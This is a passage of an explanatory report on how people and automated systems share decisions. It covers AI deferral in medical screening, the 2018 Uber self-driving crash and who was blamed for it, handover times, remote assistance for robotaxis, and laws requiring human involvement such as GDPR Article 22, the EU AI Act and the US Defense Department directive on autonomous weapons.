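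In the same study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the program was on, compared with 22.4% on days without it and 28.4% before it arrived. A trial that started after the program arrived would therefore have reported a benefit, even though the detection rate with the program was no higher than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their comparison groups had already come to depend on it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) replies that nobody can tell without checking each trial's design.

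The evidence for lost skill is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of the inspection, and Zhou considers this an important omission. The later patients may also have differed in unrecorded ways. The number of advanced adenomas (the growths that matter most) found per examination hardly changed.

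A change in attention also seems more likely than doctors losing in three months a skill they had practised for decades, and the researchers mention reduced motivation and focus. If so, the doctors might recover quickly once they knew they would be working without AI. The cause makes no difference to patients examined on the days without AI.

### When to pass a case to the doctor

This evidence bears on the appeal of deferral, in which a machine passes some cases to a person and decides the rest. Let *m*(*x*) be the chance that the machine is right on a case with features *x*, and *h*(*x*) the chance that the doctor is. If all mistakes are equally serious and the doctor's time is free, the machine should pass the case to the doctor when *h*(*x*) is greater than *m*(*x*), and otherwise decide it. No other way of choosing between the two based on *x* gets more cases right on average, because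 this rule always picks whichever is more likely to be right.

Suppose a fifth of cases are hard. The machine is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, while the doctor is right on 90% of easy cases and 85% of hard ones.

| Who decides | Easy cases (80%) | Hard cases (20%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Doctor alone | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Machine on easy cases, doctor on hard ones | 95% | 85% | 93% |
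| The same, but the doctor copies the machine on half the hard cases | 95% | 77.5% | 91.5% |

The doctor is less accurate than the machine overall, but sending some cases to the doctor still raises accuracy by three points because the two are good at different cases. Seniority and average accuracy are therefore poor guides to who should decide. If the machine were better than the doctor on both easy and hard cases, deferring to the doctor would add nothing, however uncertain the machine's predictions were on the hard ones.

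In the last row, the doctor adopts the machine's advice on half the hard cases. Accuracy on hard cases falls to 77.5%, halfway between the machine's 70% and the doctor's 85%, and half of the three-point gain disappears. A decline in the doctor's own skill would have a similar effect, and a doctor who was only 70% accurate on hard cases would add nothing. Hiding the machine's answer until the doctor has recorded a judgement would help prevent the doctor from just adopting it. Loss of skill is harder to prevent, especially if doctors see only the hard cases and, like the Patriot operators, lose their sense of what normal looks like.

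Many systems use a cruder rule and send the doctor any case where the machine's confidence falls below some threshold, which ignores how likely the doctor is to be right. If the machine has a 60% chance of being right and the doctor 55%, a cautious threshold would send the case to the doctor, who is more likely to be wrong. If the machine has a 95% chance and the doctor 99%, because the diagnosis depends on something the patient said, the machine would decide the case even though the doctor is more likely to be right.

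Some screening mistakes do more harm than others, so the choice between machine and doctor has to compare expected harms, as with the threshold for an automatic attack. It also has to account for the doctor's time. In MASAI's interim figures, at 50 readings an hour, finding one cancer took about 100 hours of a radiologist's time among scans with scores of 1 to 7, and about half an hour among scans with a score of 10, even with two readers.

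If the software had cleared all 30,464 low-scoring scans by itself, it would have spared radiologists about two-thirds of their remaining readings and missed up to six of the 244 cancers found at that screening. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time, which might well save more lives if spent on patients with symptoms. The MASAI trial did not let the software clear scans alone. Besides a medical reason for this, Lång and colleagues give a legal one, which is that a final decision by a radiologist meets established legal requirements, whereas the legal position of software that reads alone is uncertain. In the trial, one radiologist was responsible for most decisions that two would once have shared. Lång and colleagues had worried that this would make readers anxious and lead them to send more cases to consensus meetings, but the rate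 stayed almost the same.

### How a machine can learn when to defer

Nobody knows *m*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) in advance, so they have to be estimated from past cases. The usual method had been to let a program decline a case for a fixed penalty, regardless of who received it next. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed taking the next decision-maker into account. Their program learns to make a prediction and, at the same time, to set a probability of deferring. During training, it is penalised for its own errors on the cases it keeps and for the person's errors on the cases it passes on. It therefore learns to keep a case that is difficult for it if the person usually gets such cases wrong. Madras and his colleagues tested the method on data about reoffending and health with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased, and found that it could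 make the combined decisions more accurate and fairer.

Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a way to train such a system that leads to the optimal rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. A program that sorts scans into "cancer" and "no cancer" gets a third possible output, "defer". The outputs are positive numbers that add up to one, and the program chooses the largest. For each past case, training minimises

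−log *p*(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log *p*(defer).

The first term rewards the program for putting weight on the correct answer, and the second rewards it for putting weight on "defer", but only when the person was right. With enough data, the weight on each answer approaches the chance that it is correct divided by 1 + *h*(*x*), where *h*(*x*) is the chance that the person is right. The weight on "defer" approaches *h*(*x*) divided by the same number, so "defer" gets the most weight exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer.

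With the figures from the example above, the machine's best answer on a hard case gets a weight of 0.70/1.85, or 0.38, and "defer" gets 0.85/1.85, or 0.46, so the case goes to the doctor. On an easy case, the machine's best answer gets 0.95/1.90, or 0.50, and "defer" gets 0.90/1.90, or 0.47, so the machine decides.

Both methods involve training the predictive model itself, which a hospital that has bought a finished product usually can't do. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system that Google researchers and their colleagues published in 2023, works with an existing program without altering it. For each past case, it needs the program's confidence score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis, but not the scan. It estimates whether the program or the doctor was more often right in each range of scores, and marks out the ranges where the doctor should decide.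 In a test on old British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading, missed no more cancers and cut the doctors' workload by 66%. However, these results were calculated from past records, and CoDoC didn't affect what any doctor did.

All three methods need a sample of the person's decisions on cases where somebody later established the truth. In breast screening, that sample is hard to collect. A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year will see only about 30 cancers, far too few to measure that radiologist's accuracy separately for each range of scores. Pooling many radiologists' decisions provides enough cancers, but the resulting rule suits an average doctor, and the doctor on duty may differ from that average. Collecting the sample also takes time, because a missed cancer may not become apparent for two years.

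The estimates can go out of date as well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the version MASAI used. After such an update, *m*(*x*) is different and somebody should estimate the rule again. The doctor's side can move too. Past records usually show how doctors judged cases by themselves, before a machine had sent them a case labelled as difficult or shown them its own answer. If the doctors then start copying the machine, the rule will keep sending them cases on the strength of an accuracy they no longer have. (Retraining a model on the doctors' decisions raises further problems, which the section on human corrections takes up.)

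### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

On average, at least in laboratory experiments, people and AI together have not outperformed the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks that ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

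| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choices from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as a text | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

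People usually did better with AI than alone, but the combination usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) points out that outperforming people alone is an easy test when the AI is more accurate, because people can pass it by doing whatever the AI suggests. That makes it hard to see why a person is needed, apart from legal or ethical reasons.

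The third and fourth rows are the most useful for deciding who should have the last word. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so they also had to judge when to believe it. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging this. One experiment they discuss used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

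This evidence counts against a blanket rule that a person must always decide, but not against deferral, which the experiments hardly tested. Only three of them assigned separate parts of a task to people and to AI in advance, and their small average gain (+0.22) was too uncertain to support any conclusion.

The meta-analysis may also underestimate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind it. The typical experiment gave people about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether they were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. With feedback, people and AI together did about as well as the better of the two alone or slightly better (+0.12), and without it they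 did somewhat worse (−0.17), though neither figure clearly differs from zero.

Feedback made a larger difference when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no difference overall. In Berger's reanalysis, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people got explanations without feedback (−0.31), and tended to do better when they got both (+0.30). A plausible reading is that an explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and only feedback teaches people which explanations to believe. This matters for Dratsch's proposed safeguards, which include showing the system's confidence and teaching users how it reasons. But the reanalysis compared different studies, and none of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

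MASAI's radiologists learned what further tests found in the women they recalled. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback is one reason why the advantage in detection grew from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% over the whole trial. The radiologists would have heard much later, if at all, about the cancers they had missed.

MASAI doesn't directly test the meta-analysis's finding, because it had no group in which the software worked alone. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, comes closer. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers in that trial than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. On those figures, the combination found about 6% more cancers than AI alone, which would be an exception to the average result for decision tasks. However, the margins of error overlap, and the AI did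 not work entirely alone, since two radiologists examined the cases it had flagged before any woman was recalled. In a Korean trial where a single radiologist read each scan, radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, but that trial, like MASAI, compared people with AI against people without it.

A combination can also do well if the doctor and the machine judge independently and a formula merges their answers, so that nobody has to decide which answer to believe. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. That advantage depends on the doctors giving their opinions before they see the machine's, because afterwards they will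 share some of its mistakes.

England is now testing a different division of labour from Sweden's. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trial will examine whether software can replace the second human reader at 30 screening sites. *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (CNA, 2026) reports that the £10 million study will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

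## Automated driving: handing back control and taking the blame

A driver who has to take over from a car's software may have only seconds, while a doctor who receives a difficult scan can take time over it or ask a colleague. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee who sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

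### What the car detected

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it expected or did |
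|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
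| 1.2 | A bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |

Observation worked, since the radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, but orientation failed. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators often met people who did and the company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

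The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was coming. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but the driver was not told when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet away.

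The Patriot crews had to stop an action their system was about to take, whereas Vasquez had to notice, without any warning, that the car was not going to act and then act herself.

### What the driver was doing and what Uber had removed

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB concluded she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only afterwards.

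An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond in time to prevent the crash, according to the NTSB. It gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. Uber had removed or omitted much that might have made up for an inattentive driver:

- Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the rest.
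- Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road.
- A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings.
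- Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager, without experience in the field.

When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had solved the radar problem and kept Volvo's braking on. It had also removed the one-second pause, put a second employee back in the car and installed a camera that alerted drivers who looked away. Uber faced real engineering obstacles but could have overcome them before testing at 45 miles per hour.

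### Who faced charges

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

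Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at, saying it was a work messaging program on a phone on her knee while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. Vasquez had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its records show no input from her at the time.

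Uber had given the defendant a second job five months before the crash, although the prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". The second job does not explain why she was streaming a television show.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built it.

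One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press at first blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the cooling water in the reactor, and the reading operators used instead was wrong. Elish doesn't think operators get the blame after every accident. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its operators could not have known that it had malfunctioned. The harm also came to light slowly, so investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the press reported it.

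Elish discusses the Tempe crash as a likely new case. Soon after it, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. But Vasquez fits the description less well than the Three Mile Island operators do. She had a clear view, working brakes and enough time, and she can rightly be blamed for choosing to put on a television show.

Uber, however, had far more control over how dangerous a lapse would be. People are very poor at watching for rare failures in automation, as the NTSB noted, and Uber's records showed that operators used their phones. If a second employee had also looked away 34% of the time, independently of Vasquez, nobody would have been watching about 12% of the time instead of 34%. A colleague in the next seat would probably also have discouraged Vasquez from watching the television show. Only Vasquez was criminally prosecuted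 for a death that several of Uber's decisions had made more likely, which fits Elish's account.

Elish's subject is public blame rather than legal liability, and Uber did bear other consequences. It reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there. (Whether automation can leave a harm for which nobody is truly responsible is a philosophical question for the section on laws.)

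### How long a handover takes

Uber's test drivers were supposed to watch the road constantly, as drivers must in cars at level 2 of the automation scale set by SAE International, an engineering body. This scale runs from 0 to 5 and is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's. A level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At level 3, called conditional automation, drivers may stop watching but must take over when the car signals them to.

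How long drivers take to resume control depends on what counts as taking over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds for those monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for those reading a newspaper. The slowest responses took more than 20 seconds in both conditions. A review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) found a shorter average, a little under three seconds, but many of those experiments presented an emergency, and people respond faster when they can see danger.

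Drivers who respond quickly when automation hands back control do not always respond well. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those with less time acted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after automation switched off. A car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour covers about 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds.

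Even minutes may not be enough if the driver or pilot does not understand what has happened. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They had four minutes and 20 seconds before the aircraft hit the Atlantic, and for much of that time they could have recovered by lowering the nose. Elish describes how one of them kept pulling the nose up. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

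The main international rule for conditionally automated cars, UN Regulation No. 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, and later amendments raised the limit to 130. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and responsive. To hand back control, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the start of the demand. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve by itself.

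Ten seconds is enough for the typical driver in these experiments, but not for the slowest. The requirement that the car handle the situation if nobody takes over is a more important protection. Uber's software did not have to meet such a requirement, and for the hardest cases Uber relied on Vasquez to be watching already. The rule reduces the handover problem but does not remove it, because a car that stops in a motorway lane is still a hazard.

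### Three ways to assign responsibility

The simplest arrangement holds the driver responsible no matter how much the car does. This is the usual rule for driver assistance, and it resembles the American aviation rule that the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it. In December 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. LAist describes the case as apparently the first felony case of its kind.

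This rule is clear and gives drivers a reason to pay attention, but it gives the manufacturer much less reason to design for the inattention its product encourages.

A Florida jury took a second approach in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* recounts that he ran a stop sign at 65 miles per hour and hit a parked car, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was severely injured. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

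Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

The jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault, but the company owes about $243 million, nearly three-quarters of the total award. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's third was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages are supposed to punish and deter, so they need not match a defendant's share of the fault.

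Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending after business groups filed briefs in July 2026. The Chamber objects to a legal duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Both groups support Tesla. The objection to punitive damages would leave the $43 million untouched, but the Chamber wants the court to set aside the whole verdict.

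Dividing fault describes a shared loop more accurately than blaming one party alone. But the jury did so six years after the crash, and another jury could decide differently, so the verdict gives drivers and manufacturers little guidance in advance.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* tries to settle in advance who is responsible. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and a company must then answer for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence through the way the car drives while the system is engaged. If the car breaks traffic law, regulators can order the company to correct the problem, make redress or pay a penalty. Hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays victims first and later recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

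The user-in-charge still has duties, such as staying fit to drive and responding to a transition demand. If the time allowed for the handover runs out, the immunity ends and the user can become liable as a driver. The Act requires the demand to allow enough time and the vehicle to deal safely with a user who does not respond. Ministers have since sought views on how these demands should work, in the call for evidence *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*.

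Most of this is not yet in operation. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including authorisation. A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed in September 2026. The principles are meant to hold automated vehicles to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.

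Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have gained immunity under the British scheme, because Vasquez's car was an experimental vehicle under supervision and McGee's had only driver assistance. The Act protects people only in vehicles that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves, so a driver who wrongly believes that a car qualifies could be in serious trouble. New marketing rules address this risk. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* explains that from 7 January 2027 they will restrict the terms companies can use, apparently to clearly distinguish self-driving systems from those that always need a human driver.

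### Robotaxis that ask a person for advice

Elish notes that Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, decided it could not reasonably solve the handover problem and stopped working on cars that would need their drivers to take over in difficult moments. Waymo's robotaxis have nobody behind the wheel. When one encounters a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can request guidance from a remote worker.

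Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes an arrangement that reverses the usual order of authority. The car contacts a worker, whose answer the software can use or reject. The worker contributes to orientation, but the software makes the final decision. Nobody watches the cars continuously, so there is no human on the loop either.

Companies disclosed much of what is publicly known about this work after Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven of them in February 2026. All seven refused to reveal how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But Waymo's other figures show that the average ride can't involve much human attention. The company had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes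 per ride, though that would be enough for several short answers.

The reversal of authority is not complete. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a US-based Waymo team that deals with crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle. By contrast, Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving division after the Tempe crash, allows no remote driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that if no one answers a truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

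May Mobility, another of the seven, uses something closer to joint consent. When the vehicle proposes a choice outside its pre-approved behaviour, a remote worker can approve it, but the software must then validate the approval and can still reject or delay it.

All the companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because of an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. One incident does not show how often this happens, but it exposes a weakness in relying on the car to reject bad advice. The software can reject advice to drive into an obstacle it has detected, but a car requests help when it is uncertain about the situation, which is also when it is least able to tell that the answer is wrong.

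Markey's office is also concerned about who gives the advice and how quickly it arrives. About half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas, some in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence rather than an American one. The typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for overseas workers and 150 for those in the United States. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter a great deal for remote driving, but less for a stationary car waiting for an answer. A worker's ability to recognise an American school bus signal probably matters more than the extra 100 milliseconds.

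A remote worker could become a new moral crumple zone, with less information than Vasquez had and no brake pedal. Blaming the worker would be hard to justify, because the companies insist that their software makes every driving decision. If that is true, the company that built the software should be responsible when the software accepts bad advice, even if the worker was careless in giving it. Aurora records every session and links it to the worker who handled it, so after a crash there should at least be evidence of the truck's request and the worker's reply.

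## Laws that require a person in the decision

Britain's law on self-driving cars can release the person in the driving seat from blame, but many other laws require a person where a machine could act alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, restricts decisions about people that machines make alone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers weapons that can choose their own targets. It is the department's own internal order, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

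| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on someone | High-risk AI, such as software for hiring or lending | Autonomous and semi-autonomous American weapons |
| What the person does | Makes the decision or, under some exceptions, reviews it on request | Watches the system and steps in if necessary | Judges how, when, where and why to use force |
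| Approval of each action | Required unless an exception applies | Not required, with one exception | Not required |
| If person and machine disagree | The person's view prevails | The overseer can override or stop the system | The operator can halt a supervised weapon, but perhaps not an unsupervised one |

None of these texts sets a minimum time for the person to think. Whether a hurried approval is enough depends on how courts and officials read the words "solely", "effectively" and "appropriate".

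### A credit score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are still allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human review it.

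A company could try to get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve" all day. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than token and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whom Uber had cut off from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

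The rule is harder to apply when the machine and the person belong to different organisations. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. It does the observing and much of the orienting, while a bank decides whether to lend. After a bank refused one applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision, not SCHUFA.

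The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that this calculation was automated. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan, so the score itself seriously affected the applicant. The EU court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly".

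The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank could say that a person had made it, but would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but would not owe the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions.

The ruling places a legal decision at what Boyd would have called the orientation stage. By the same reasoning, the flag on a benefits claim might count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because a caseworker who agrees with 95% of flags may be careless, or the flags may be very good. Knowing what the caseworker does when a flag is wrong would be more informative.

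### Overseers under the AI Act

Article 14 applies to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, including those that sort job applicants, score borrowers or help to decide who gets welfare benefits. Their makers must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
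- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These overseers are on the loop, because the system can act without their approval. A program that rejected job applicants by itself could satisfy Article 14 if a supervisor could follow what it was doing and stop it, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid it.

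The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though other laws can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. In the automation-bias experiments, two people working together did no better than one. Separate checks should work better, although a blurred image could mislead both people.

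The duty to "remain aware" of automation bias looks like the weakest part of the article, because in those experiments teaching people about the bias did not help them notice what the machine had missed.

Under the original Act, Article 14 would have started to apply to uses such as hiring and credit on 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as toys. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not govern a European army's use of a targeting program like Maven.

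### Human judgment without approval of each shot

Directive 3000.09 requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it, even if an operator can halt it. Under the directive, picking out a particular formation of tanks counts as selecting a target group, but telling the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model does not.

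The human judgment can come long before the shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require them to control it manually. Suppose a commander establishes that the only radar trucks in a ten-kilometre square belong to the enemy, and sends a drone to destroy any it finds there in the next two hours. The drone finds a truck after 90 minutes and fires. The commander may have exercised appropriate judgment without ever seeing that truck. But if a truck carrying a civilian weather radar has since entered the square, the judgment is out of date. The directive limits this danger by requiring the weapon to keep to the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, to stop or ask for more instructions.

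Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or massed attacks are exempt from these reviews, and Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit that description. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews when the need is urgent. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, which probably include planning software such as Maven.

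American officials describe "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible term. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani for a Lieber Institute series on these weapons, gives a good reason for this. A defence against incoming drones may need less human input in the moment than an armed drone searching for targets in a city. But a flexible standard is also hard to break. A commander who spent 20 seconds on a decision could call that appropriate in the circumstances, and nothing in the text would clearly prove otherwise.

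### Weapons policy in 2026

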